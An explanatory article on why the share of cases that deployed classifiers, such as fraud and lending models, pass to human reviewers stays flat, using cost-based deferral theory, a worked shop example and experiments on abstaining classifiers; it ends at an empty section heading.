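# Why deferral rates plateau in deployed classifiers and what that predicts for AI agents

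## Deferral rates and four explanations for a plateau

Many organisations use software for routine decisions and have employees handle the rest. For example, a fraud model clears most of an online shop's orders, and a lending model approves most of a lender's loans. A deferral occurs when a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, and the deferral rate is the share of all incoming cases that the system defers. In several industries, this rate appears to have stayed nearly flat for years even though the models kept improving. Such a stretch is a plateau, and the cases that a mature system still defers are its residue.

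### An order in the review queue

The payment company Stripe has a fraud product, Radar, that gives each of a shop's card payments a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk, and 75 or more means high risk, which Radar blocks by default. One sample payment in that documentation scores 68. Radar doesn't block it but sends it to the shop's manual review queue.

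An employee then opens the payment on a screen that, according to Stripe's *Review payments*, shows the amount, the customer's details, the factors behind the score, and other payments from the same card or IP address. Stripe suggests adding a Street View link to the delivery address so that the reviewer can see whether it might be a freight forwarder. The reviewer can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report fraud. The payment has usually gone through by this point, so in practice the reviewer is deciding whether to refund it before the parcel ships.

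The model is a classifier, which assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories (here, honest or fraudulent). Its confidence is the probability it gives to its best answer. An estimated 3% chance of fraud means 97% confidence that the order is honest, and an estimated 55% chance means 55% confidence that it is fraudulent. The threshold is the confidence below which the system defers to a person. With a threshold of 90%, the system decides every order whose estimated chance of fraud is at most 10% or at least 90%, and a person decides the rest. A Stripe score of 68 need not mean a 68% chance of fraud, but orders with scores in a middle band likewise go to a person.

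*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates the study of classifiers that can abstain to at least 1970. Modern notation, as in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), uses h for the classifier, g for its confidence score and τ for the threshold. The system answers h(x) when g(x, h) ≥ τ and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. The deferral rate is one minus coverage if every case passes through the model and every abstention goes to a person, but these two conditions cause a lot of trouble in practice.

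Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about nine in ten of the orders it is 90% confident about. An overconfident model defers too little at any given threshold. Best achievable confidence is the highest confidence that the inputs can justify, whatever the model. Suppose 100 orders are identical in every field the model receives, and 85 of them are honest. No model can justifiably be more than 85% sure about any of them. With a 90% threshold, a well-calibrated model will send all orders like these to a person until somebody changes the inputs or the threshold.

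### A share of what?

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders in a month. Before any model runs, simple rules accept 7,000 of them (returning customers, small baskets) and refuse 500 (cards on a block list). The model scores the other 2,500, clearing 1,700 and flagging 800 as suspicious. It refuses 300 of the flagged orders outright and sends 500 to a person. The shop can truthfully report three very different rates. The last column of the table shows them a year later, after the shop has widened its rules to accept another 1,000 easy orders.

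| Denominator | This year | Next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All orders | 500 of 10,000 = 5% | 500 of 10,000 = 5% |
| Orders the rules leave to the model | 500 of 2,500 = 20% | 500 of 1,500 = 33% |
| Orders the model flags | 500 of 800 = 62.5% | 500 of 800 = 62.5% |

The middle rate jumps by 13 points even though nobody reviews any more orders. Real pipelines are more complicated. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes a system in which rules applied after the model accept a transaction, decline it or raise an alert, depending on the score and on features such as the amount. Staff can switch these rules on and off at any time. *Case management*, documentation from Adyen, another payment company, adds that a transaction blocked by any one rule never reaches review. A merchant can therefore lower its deferral rate by refusing more customers.

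Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin, changed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate in the summer of 2026. In Intercom's example, a business has 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin is active in 750 of them, has the chance to answer in 500 and resolves 250. Its resolution rate is 33% under the old definition (250 out of 750) and 50% under the new one (250 out of 500), though the agent is no better and still resolves 25% of all conversations.

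In general, the share of decisions made by automation is not one minus the deferral rate, because the two figures often count different things. Fin's resolution rate was 25%, but some of the customers in the other 75% typed "Hi", never asked anything and left, so people didn't deal with all of them. The 25% may also be too high, since Fin can count a conversation as resolved if the customer didn't ask for a person and didn't complain.

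The lender Upstart reports in its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated, against 92% a year earlier. This figure covers only completed loans. Only 19.7% of the rate inquiries that Upstart considers legitimate became loans, so the figure leaves out most inquiries, including any from applicants who gave up when an employee asked for another document. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, Upstart measures automation only up to approval, because some jurisdictions require human action before the money moves. The remaining 9% is therefore the share of completed loans in which Upstart's own staff had to step in before a certain point. The deferral rate over all applications may be close to 9% or very different.

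Content moderation has the same problem on a larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to give users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion of these statements from a six-month window, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. The form in the Commission's *API and Schema* has separate fields for automated detection and automated decision, and a decision can be fully, partially or not automated. The remaining 57% is not a deferral rate, because it includes manual decisions on posts that no classifier ever scored, such as when a moderator acts on a user's complaint. The database also omits posts that a classifier scored and left alone, since these generate no statement.

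The deferral rate can also exceed the share of cases that people review. With one Adyen setting, a merchant has seven days to reject a transaction in the review queue. If the merchant does nothing, Adyen accepts the transaction and logs the case as expired. That transaction belongs in the deferral rate, even though no one reviewed it.

### The four explanations

Suppose the order that scored 68 is for a €1,200 camera going to an address the customer has never used. There are four main explanations for why an order like this might still be deferred to a person after five more years of model development.

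One explanation is label noise: the recorded answers the model learns from are wrong, or competent people disagree given the same facts. In what the trade calls friendly fraud, for example, a customer receives a camera and then disputes the charge with their bank. The shop's records then contain a "fraudulent" order that looked honest because the real cardholder placed it. Reviewers add noise too. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating credit card fraud investigations, notes that investigators' findings usually go back into the detection system as new rules or training data, presumably including their mistakes. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the scams in which a victim authorised the payment. These percentages aren't measurements, but it seems right that analysts would stop fewer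 of the scams. Reviewers also get tired, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for ignoring this.

Information is missing when a fact that would settle the case is not among the system's inputs. For example, the new address may belong to the customer's sister and the camera may be a birthday present, and one phone call would confirm this. Stripe acknowledges that a shop may know things about a payment from dealing with the customer, whatever Stripe's network data show. Label noise and missing information both lower the best achievable confidence, and they look alike from inside the model. The difference matters to the reviewer, who can find a missing fact but may do no better than the model where experts disagree about the same facts.

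Another explanation is distribution shift, a change in the incoming cases after training. When the shop starts selling in a new country, the model must score customers unlike any it has seen. Adyen recommends manual review for merchants who expand into high-risk markets. Thieves may also notice which orders go through and copy them. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the right answer is unclear, from novelty rejection, where the model had little or no training data on similar cases. If new kinds of case arrive as fast as the model learns the old ones, the deferral rate may not fall. Shift also gives firms a reason to keep some human review. *FAA Framework* stresses random checks as a way to find fraud patterns that the current model would miss.

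The fourth explanation is a business threshold, a deferral rule that follows from costs, staffing, law, liability or customer preference and has little to do with what the model can do. Adyen gives the example of a rule that sends every transaction above €1,000 to review, so a person reviews the €1,200 camera purchase even if the model is certain. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), a set of interviews with merchants and platform workers, found platforms that have people handle requests for a refund without a return but accept some losses on cheap items. Sometimes the reason is authority, the right to make or approve a decision, which a person may hold even when the system is more accurate. At the fashion retailer Zalando, automated scores come first but human analysts make the final decision to cancel an order, according to *Detecting organized eCommerce fraud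 using scalable categorical clustering* (2019).

Staffing levels can produce a plateau even when the model improves. *PixSim* tunes its alert threshold so that the alerts would keep five analysts busy. A firm that works this way will send those analysts about the same number of cases whether its model is good or bad, although a better model will choose the cases better. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes systems that fix coverage in advance and minimise errors from systems that fix a tolerable error rate and maximise coverage. A better model can reduce deferrals only in the second kind. When coverage is fixed, the deferral rate is flat because somebody set it, so it can't be used to judge the model.

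Several of these explanations can hold at once, even for one order. Suppose that of the shop's 500 deferred orders, 300 are above €1,000, 350 have low confidence, and 150 meet both conditions. A perfect model would free only the 200 orders deferred solely for low confidence, so the deferral rate would fall from 5% of all orders to 3% and no further. Someone who counted the reasons for each deferral would find low confidence in 70% of the cases and might expect a much bigger drop.

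Separating the causes is hard in the laboratory as well. Rabanser and Papernot compare a real classifier with an ideal one that accepts cases in exact order of how likely it is to be right. They show that five sources of error together bound the shortfall in accuracy: irreducible noise, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking of cases by confidence, small samples, and a last term that covers distribution shift and faulty implementation. Label noise and missing information both fall under irreducible noise. Business thresholds have no term because the bound holds at any chosen coverage. In the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser acknowledges that the terms interact. A larger model, for example, often improves both its answers and its ranking, so it is difficult to attribute a change to one cause.

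### A slow decline instead

Another possibility is that there is no plateau. A deferral rate that starts at 10% and falls by 5% of its value each year is 9.5% after one year and 8.1% after four, which looks flat in a survey with a margin of error of two points. After ten years it is 6%, a clear decline. Upstart's move from 92% to 91% can't show whether a plateau exists, because it covers a single year in rounded figures and the company warns that the mix of loan products can change the number.

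To tell the two apart, a researcher would want monthly deferral counts from a single system over five to ten years, always divided by all incoming cases. The record should also include the date of every change to the rules and the threshold, and the error rate among the cases the system decided itself, because a firm can cut its deferral rate by tolerating more mistakes. It should include staffing and case volume as well, since these can change the rate without any improvement in the model. For example, if five analysts review 500 orders a month while the shop grows from 10,000 monthly orders to 20,000, the deferral rate halves.

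Replaying old cases would also help. Cybersource's *Decision Manager*, a fraud-screening product, lets a merchant test a new strategy on its past transactions. If this year's model would have deferred far fewer of the 2021 orders at the same error rate, but the live deferral rate has not moved, then the model improved and something else offset the improvement. The method is limited because nobody learns whether a blocked order was really fraudulent. Stripe alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments to measure its models, presumably in part for this reason.

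### Where agents differ

A classifier receives one fixed set of inputs and gives one answer. An AI agent, a system that pursues a task by using software tools, takes many steps, can look for more information, and can stop midway. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) shows the contrast with a case nearly the same as the camera example. The agent gets a one-line ticket about a flagged order or refund request and has to work through five to ten pages of a shop's administration system, including the customer's profile, the full order history and related accounts. It can then approve, deny, request evidence or escalate, among other verdicts. The agent can look up some of the information the classifier lacked, though probably not the sister's birthday. Agents can also work on the cases a classifier defers. *FAA Framework* tried a language-model investigator on the borderline cases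 where a fraud detector was least confident.

Escalation is deferral by an agent, which stops to ask a person for information, a choice, permission or a takeover. Not all of these requests come from uncertainty. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic's coding agent asks for clarification as needed, but it also requires permission to run commands or edit files unless the user has turned on automatic approval. The permission requests come from a business threshold and would appear however capable the model was. A user can also pause the agent at any time, but this is an interruption, not an escalation.

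The denominator of the deferral rate is also harder to define for agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents, and an interaction can be a single step or an afternoon's work. An agent that takes forty steps to finish a task and asks one question has a deferral rate of 2.5% by step and 100% by task.

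## Theory: how costs and uncertainty set the deferral rate

The usual theory derives the deferral threshold from the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake. The calculation is simplest for a system that makes one decision per case, such as a fraud model, and harder for an agent, which has to choose whether to defer at every step.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that reviewing an order costs a shop $4 of an employee's time. A wrong decision costs it $80 on average, whether the shop ships to a thief or turns away an honest customer. If the model has probability p of being right about an order, letting it decide costs (1 − p) × $80 on average. Assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes, so a review costs $4 and nothing more. Review is then cheaper whenever (1 − p) × 80 > 4, which means p < 0.95. In general, the system should defer when

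p < 1 − (review cost / error cost).

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state it for any measure of loss. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and defers if that loss exceeds the cost of deferring. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the model's confidence is well calibrated.

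Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a lender whose reviews cost $400 and whose errors cost $8,000 should also use a threshold of 0.95. In practice the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses a separate error cost for each answer. If turning away an honest customer cost the shop only $20, the model could refuse an order without review once the probability of fraud reached 80%. Accepting an order without review would still require a 95% probability that it was honest.

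Now suppose the shop receives 10,000 orders a month, in three groups, and every mistake costs $80.

| Group | Share of orders | Best achievable confidence | Expected cost if the model decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 80% | 0.995 | $0.40 |
| Middle | 12% | 0.97 | $2.40 |
| Hard | 8% | 0.80 | $16.00 |

Only the hard orders cost more than $4 to automate, so a model that reaches the best achievable confidence defers 8% of all orders. Any error cost between $20 and about $133 gives the same rate. If the error cost rises to $200, perhaps because the shop starts selling more expensive cameras, the threshold rises to 0.98, the middle group falls below it, and the deferral rate rises to 20%. Real orders don't fall into three distinct groups, but where most cases are either very easy or very hard, costs can change a lot without changing the deferral rate.

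Miscalibration also changes the deferral rate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a model which overstates its confidence by a constant amount acts as if its threshold were lower by that amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. The shop's model would defer 20% of orders if it understated its confidence by three points, and none if it overstated its confidence by 16 points, because its stated confidence on the hard orders would then be 0.96.

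### Why better models stop helping

A new model usually falls short of the best achievable confidence. Suppose the shortfall is six points in every group for version 1 and halves with each later version. Version 1 reaches only 0.935 on the easy orders, below the 0.95 threshold, so it defers everything. Version 2 reaches 0.965 on the easy orders and 0.94 on the middle ones, and defers 20%. Version 3 reaches 0.955 on the middle orders and defers 8%. All later versions also defer 8%, because their confidence on the hard orders can't exceed 0.80. The deferral rate therefore doesn't show that the model is still improving after version 3, as its error rate on the orders it decides falls from 2.3% towards 0.8%.

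*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about the best model, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the link between inputs and answers, and it remains even when the exact probabilities are known. For example, someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about a coin toss, but a dictionary can resolve only the first uncertainty.

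A better model can also raise the deferral rate. An early model might give the best available answer to every order but assign all of them the same confidence, 97.6%. It would be well calibrated, because 97.6% of its answers are right, and it would defer nothing. If a later version can identify the hard group and defers 8% of orders, the shop's monthly bill for errors and reviews falls from $18,880 to $9,280.

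Improving a classifier changes its deferral rate only if it moves cases across the confidence threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about confident cases: with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The same is true of cases below the threshold. If a better address check raised the probability of a correct answer on the hard orders from 0.80 to 0.90, the model would make half as many mistakes on them, but the shop would still review every one because 0.90 is below its threshold.

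Three other kinds of change can move the best achievable confidence itself, or the mix of cases around it.

New inputs can lower the deferral rate by making some hard cases easier to classify. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's illustrations, two classes overlap on one feature but separate completely when the model receives a second, so the uncertainty was irreducible only given the original input. If the shop bought delivery records that lifted half of the hard group to 0.99, its deferral rate would fall from 8% to 4%. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that useful extra inputs reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average but can increase it for particular cases. In its example, a property listing looks almost certain not to sell until the model learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which brings the odds closer to even. Extra inputs also make a model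 harder to fit, so deferrals may rise before they fall.

Label noise lowers the model's confidence. Suppose clerical errors randomly flip 4% of the recorded answers between honest and fraudulent. A probability of p then becomes 0.96p + 0.04(1 − p), and the three groups drop to 0.955, 0.932 and 0.776. The middle group falls below the threshold, and the deferral rate rises from 8% to 20%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) similarly replaces labels at random in its experiments to raise aleatoric uncertainty without changing the inputs. The shop's extra reviews waste money, since the model is still right about 97% of the middle orders and only errors in the records make it look less accurate.

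Distribution shift changes the deferral rate by changing the mix of orders. If a new type of order, with a best achievable confidence of 0.70, makes up 5% of traffic, the rate becomes 5% + 0.95 × 8% = 12.6%. This assumes that the model's confidence on the new orders is well calibrated. If the model wrongly assigns them a confidence of 0.97, the rate falls to 7.6%, and the model decides 500 unfamiliar orders a month and gets about 150 of them wrong. A falling rate can therefore also be a sign of shift.

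### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers do err. If their error rate is e, a review costs $4 plus e × $80, and the threshold becomes

1 − (review cost / error cost) − e.

A model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking, according to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026). If asking costs 5% as much as an error, the model should defer to a perfect reviewer when its confidence is 0.95 or lower. If the reviewer has a 2% error rate, that threshold falls to 0.93. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) also includes a separate cost term for the reviewer.

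At a threshold of 0.93 the shop still defers 8%, but two of the jumps described above depend on reviewers being perfect or nearly so. With $200 errors and reviewers who are wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.96, so the middle group stays automated and the shop still defers 8%. The jump to 20% requires reviewers who are wrong less than 1% of the time. The jump from label noise depends on treating reviewers as perfect. If the shop judged them against the same faulty records, they would appear to be wrong 4% of the time, the threshold would drop to 0.91, and the middle group would stay automated.

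Whether review is worthwhile depends on the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases, which may be much higher than their average. Automating a hard order costs $16, so a review pays for itself only if the reviewer is wrong less than 15% of the time on such orders. If the reviewer has the same facts as the model and no way to get more, the same limit on achievable confidence applies to both. A review then costs $4 plus 20% of $80, or $20, which is $4 more than automating the order, so the shop would do better to defer nothing. A deferral rate is therefore not very informative by itself. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in businesses, makes the same point and evaluates what happens after review as part of the system.

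Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't justify a plateau. The reviewer has to bring either information or authority.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether experts use information beyond the recorded inputs. The test is to pair cases with identical inputs, swap the experts' decisions within each pair, and check whether the decisions now fit the outcomes less well. If the experts use only the recorded inputs, swapping should make no systematic difference. The paper applies the test to emergency doctors' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The inputs were the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. Among 1,000 such pairs, swapping the decisions added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. The doctors were evidently using something that the score leaves out, perhaps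 whether a patient took blood thinners.

Yet the doctors were less accurate than a rule of admitting every patient who scored above 1. The rule was right 60% of the time, against 55% for the doctors, and caught almost the same share of serious cases (98% against 99%). Handing these decisions to the doctors would have slightly reduced accuracy, even though they had extra information. Any gain would have to come from combining that information with the score. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an extreme case where the answer depends on two features, and the model is given only one while the expert is given only the other. Even an ideal rule for choosing between their answers has limited accuracy, while a system that uses both features is always right.

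People who combine an AI's assessment with their own judgment can count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's assessment as independent of their own evidence when the two overlap. If the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, that person decides better without the assessment. A review screen that shows the AI's risk score beside the facts behind it seems to encourage this mistake.

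*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) argues that even new information is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. Suppose a phone call could at worst lower the chance that a hard order is honest from 80% to 60%. If rejecting an honest order costs as much as shipping a dishonest one, the shop would ship the order either way, so the call is wasted.

If a law or contract requires a person's approval, deciding without it carries a penalty, F, even when the answer is right. The cost of automation becomes (1 − p) × $80 + F. Once F exceeds the full cost of a review, the system should defer the case at any confidence, including 100%, so a review can be worth paying for even if the reviewer knows nothing that the model doesn't.

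Reviewers' accuracy also varies over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the shop's reviewers started the day with a 2% error rate and it rose by 11 percentage points, the right threshold would fall from 0.93 to 0.82 by late morning. The paper therefore makes the deferral rule depend on how often the expert has recently been right.

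### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot approach the problem through accuracy instead of cost. Let a be the model's accuracy when it decides every case. If it could rank its answers perfectly, with all the right ones first, its accuracy would be 100% at any coverage up to a, and a divided by coverage beyond that. The selective-classification gap is the distance between this ideal and the accuracy that the model really achieves at a given coverage. In their theorem, the five sources of error that bound this gap are:

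- Bayes noise, which is one minus the best achievable confidence, averaged over the cases the model accepts.
- Approximation error, which is how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier on those cases.
- Ranking error, which is the accuracy the system loses by accepting the wrong cases, compared with accepting the same number of those likeliest to be right.
- Statistical noise from a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases.
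- A residual for incomplete training, distribution shift and minor faults such as tied scores.

For the shop's best model, a is 97.6%. At 92% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the real figure is 99.2%, a gap of about 0.8 points, all of it Bayes noise. The model that gave every order the same confidence would be only 97.6% accurate at that coverage, and its ranking error would be 1.5 points. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap. When the shop's best model decides every order, for example, the gap is zero by definition, although the Bayes term is 2.4 points. The theorem also counts every mistake equally, whatever its cost.

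Rabanser and Papernot also show that recalibration does little to close the gap. For example, multiplying every confidence by 0.97 leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so at 92% coverage the model accepts the same orders as before. But at a fixed threshold of 0.95, the same rescaling would lower the middle group's confidence to 0.941 and raise deferrals from 8% to 20%.

The Bayes term doesn't separate label noise from missing information because it depends only on the model's inputs and the recorded answers. For a hard order at 0.80, the formula gives 0.20 if one in five such orders is fraudulent and a phone call would reveal which. It also gives 0.20 if investigators with the whole file disagree one time in five.

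Distinguishing noisy labels from missing information requires more data. Rabanser and Papernot recommend estimating the noise with repeated labels, which are several people's independent answers to the same case. Suppose five investigators each look into the same order and can phone the customer. If they mostly agree on orders where the model's confidence is 0.80, the model probably lacks a fact that they can find. If they split, the labels are noisy. The other test is to give the model an additional input. If its confidence rises, information was missing. If it doesn't, the shop may just have added the wrong input.

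Repeated labels can also remove some of the noise. If clerical errors are independent, taking the majority of three records cuts a 4% error rate to about 0.5%. That brings the shop's middle group back up to 0.966 and the deferral rate back down from 20% to 8%. Taking the majority wouldn't correct an error that all three clerks copied from the same faulty form.

### Quotas and queues

Franc and colleagues prove that a firm should defer the cases whose expected loss is above a cut-off, whether it has a fixed review quota, minimises total cost, or maximises coverage under a ceiling on errors. It may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the cut-off. Only the calculation of the cut-off differs between the three, so a single month's decisions can't reveal whether a cost or a quota produced them.

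With capacity for 500 reviews a month, the shop defers 5% of orders however good its model is. The 800 hard orders all have the same confidence, so the shop picks 500 of them at random for review and lets the model decide the other 300, which leads to about 60 mistakes. If the shop hired more staff and had to fill 1,000 review slots, it would also review 200 middle orders, spending $4 on each to avoid an expected loss of $2.40. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* avoids this by treating the quota as a maximum, so the system defers the cases with the largest expected savings and stops when deferring more would save nothing. Any quota above 800 then gives a rate of 8%, and a better model or new inputs can lower that rate further.

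Other versions add constraints. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) allocates cases among several reviewers, each with a limited workload. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) limits errors and caps the share of documents that people can review. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system does not qualify to run unattended, and its operator must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

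A review backlog can limit deferrals as a quota does, but the limit changes with the length of the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) replace the review cost in Chow's rule with the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the extra wait that each deferred case causes for those behind it. If a busy queue adds $6 to the shop's $4 review cost, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.875. If it adds more than $12, even the hard orders go through without review. When the queue is full, the system can't defer at all.

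Saketos and colleagues also identify a reason to keep deferring cases that the model might handle. In their setting, the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy on one kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the true figure as reviews accumulate. Such a system would probably defer heavily at first, and its deferral rate would then fall and settle, even if the model never changed.

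### What each explanation predicts

Each row of the table considers one explanation on its own and assumes a well-calibrated model that is already close to its best achievable confidence. The percentages come from the shop. In four of the five rows, a better model with the same inputs leaves the deferral rate flat, so you can't identify the cause from a plateau alone. The other columns distinguish the explanations better, especially if someone also records the error rate.

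| Explanation | Model improves, same inputs | Inputs added | Labels repeated | Time passes without retraining | Costs or staffing change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label noise | Flat | Little change | Falls if the errors are independent (20% to 8%) | Flat | Moves if the threshold crosses a group of cases |
| Missing information | Flat | Falls (8% to 4%) | Little change; people who can look up the fact agree | Flat | Moves if the threshold crosses a group of cases (8% to 20%) |
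| Distribution shift | Falls if the new model has learned the new cases, then rises as others arrive | Falls if the inputs help with the new cases | Little change | Rises (8% to 12.6%), or errors rise if the model is overconfident | Moves if the threshold crosses a group of cases |
| Business threshold: mandatory review | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat unless more cases meet the rule | Flat until somebody changes the rule |
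| Business threshold: fixed review quota | Flat, with fewer errors | Flat, with fewer errors | Flat, perhaps with fewer errors | Flat, with more errors if cases change | Moves with review capacity |

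## Controlled experiments on classifiers that abstain

In a live system, the model, the cases and the threshold tend to change together. With a fixed set of test cases, researchers can change either the model or the threshold and keep the other constant. Many of these experiments report an accuracy-coverage curve, which shows how a model's accuracy on the cases it decides varies with coverage, the share of cases it decides. A model with a higher curve can defer fewer cases for the same error rate.

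### Noise and model size

Rabanser and Papernot started with "two moons", a toy problem in which points form two interlocking crescents and the model predicts which crescent each point came from. As they spread the crescents further into each other, the curve fell. They call this label noise, but it is closer to missing information, because the labels stay correct while a point's position indicates its crescent less reliably. Replacing a simple linear model with a small neural network narrowed the gap between the curve and the ideal.

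The experiments also included image classifiers and two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google language model. The table gives the selective-classification gap, averaged over all levels of coverage. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

| Test | Comparison | Average gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | Small, medium and large network | 8.6, 3.3 and 3.1 |
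| CIFAR-100, small network | Before and after rescaling confidence | 8.6 and 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | One network and an average of five | 8.6 and 6.5 |
| MMLU | 4 billion and 12 billion parameters | 10.7 and 8.2 |
| MMLU, smaller model | Easiest and noisiest quarter of questions | 1.8 and 31.6 |

In Rabanser and Papernot's photograph test, the first increase in network size narrowed the gap by 5.3 points and the second by only 0.2. On MMLU, the larger language model was also more accurate, at 74.5% compared with 59.6% for the smaller one. To make no mistakes, a model must defer at least every question it would get wrong. That minimum fell from 40.4% of questions to 25.5%, but the real deferral rate would be higher because neither model ranks its answers perfectly.

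The contrast between easy and noisy questions probably exaggerates the effect of noise, because the researchers sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. A question that is hard for language models could end up in the noisy quarter even if its answer key is correct.

### Cleaning the labels

*AutoRefine* (2026) tests label noise more directly. The researchers took 185 proposed code changes, each labelled as merged or abandoned, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A language model then reviewed the labels and could set aside any that seemed unreliable. It set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes that the researchers had relabelled as abandoned, but only 16 of the 73 that really were abandoned. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%.

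The model rarely caught the opposite mistake, keeping 19 of the 22 false "pass" labels on failed changes. In a second set of 127 tasks, where the code didn't reveal failures, noise fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but discarding every "fail" label would have worked just as well. An automated check like this seems to need visible evidence of the right answer. It would probably miss a fraudulent order that looks honest and is marked honest in the shop's records.

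Knowing where the noise is can also improve the choice of cases to defer. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) used a classifier to choose which laboratory experiments to run in a search for enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. The classifier skipped 20% of the experiments. Choosing which ones to skip by a disagreement score designed for noisy labels, instead of by ordinary confidence, raised the success rate of the remaining experiments by 10.7%. Neither this study nor *AutoRefine* measured how many decisions a classifier deferred before and after label cleaning, so the fall from 20% to 8% in the shop example is still a calculation rather than a measured result.

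### Why rescaling confidence rarely helps

Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for overconfidence, divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. In Rabanser and Papernot's small image network, it reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 14.2 points to 0.8. But the selective-classification gap barely changed, because the network still ranked its cases in almost the same order.

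Temperature scaling can change the order of cases ranked by confidence only when there are three or more possible answers. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, the model gives its top answer a probability of 57.6% in one case and splits the rest evenly between two other answers. In another case, it gives its top answer 51.2% and puts nearly all the rest on one other answer. At a temperature of 3, the top probabilities become 41.1% and 42.8%, so the order reverses. Such reversals require an unusual combination of scores.

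Averaging five separately trained networks helped more, presumably because the networks disagree on some doubtful cases, which lowers the average confidence on them. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small extra network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, this network predicted mistakes considerably better than the classifier's own confidence did. Some deferrals that look unavoidable may therefore come from a confidence score that doesn't use all the information in the classifier's internal features.

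*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) shows how imperfect ranking leads to extra deferrals. Its classifier sorts viruses for gene therapy by the genetic cargo they carry. Recalibration raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.5%. Deferring 34.5% of the 310 samples, or about 107, cut the error rate on the rest to 6.9%. These figures imply that the classifier would have got about 37 of the deferred samples wrong and 70 right. If it had deferred only mistakes, it would have reached the same error rate by deferring about 32 samples, or 10%. Better confidence scores could close part of that 24-point difference, but some of it must reflect real ambiguity, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

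Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, likewise found that temperature scaling didn't improve deferral, this time for software that traces blood vessels in images of the retina. This is weak evidence, because the scaling didn't improve calibration either. Changing how uncertainty was estimated did make a difference. Comparing the model's answers on flipped and rotated copies of an image gave a wrong pixel a higher uncertainty than a right one 88% of the time, against 72% for randomly switching off parts of the network. The best combination of estimate and deferral rule cut the error rate on accepted pixels by about 80% while deferring 25% of pixels. A clinic would review whole images rather than single pixels, so its deferral rate could be very different.

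### Small changes in cost settings

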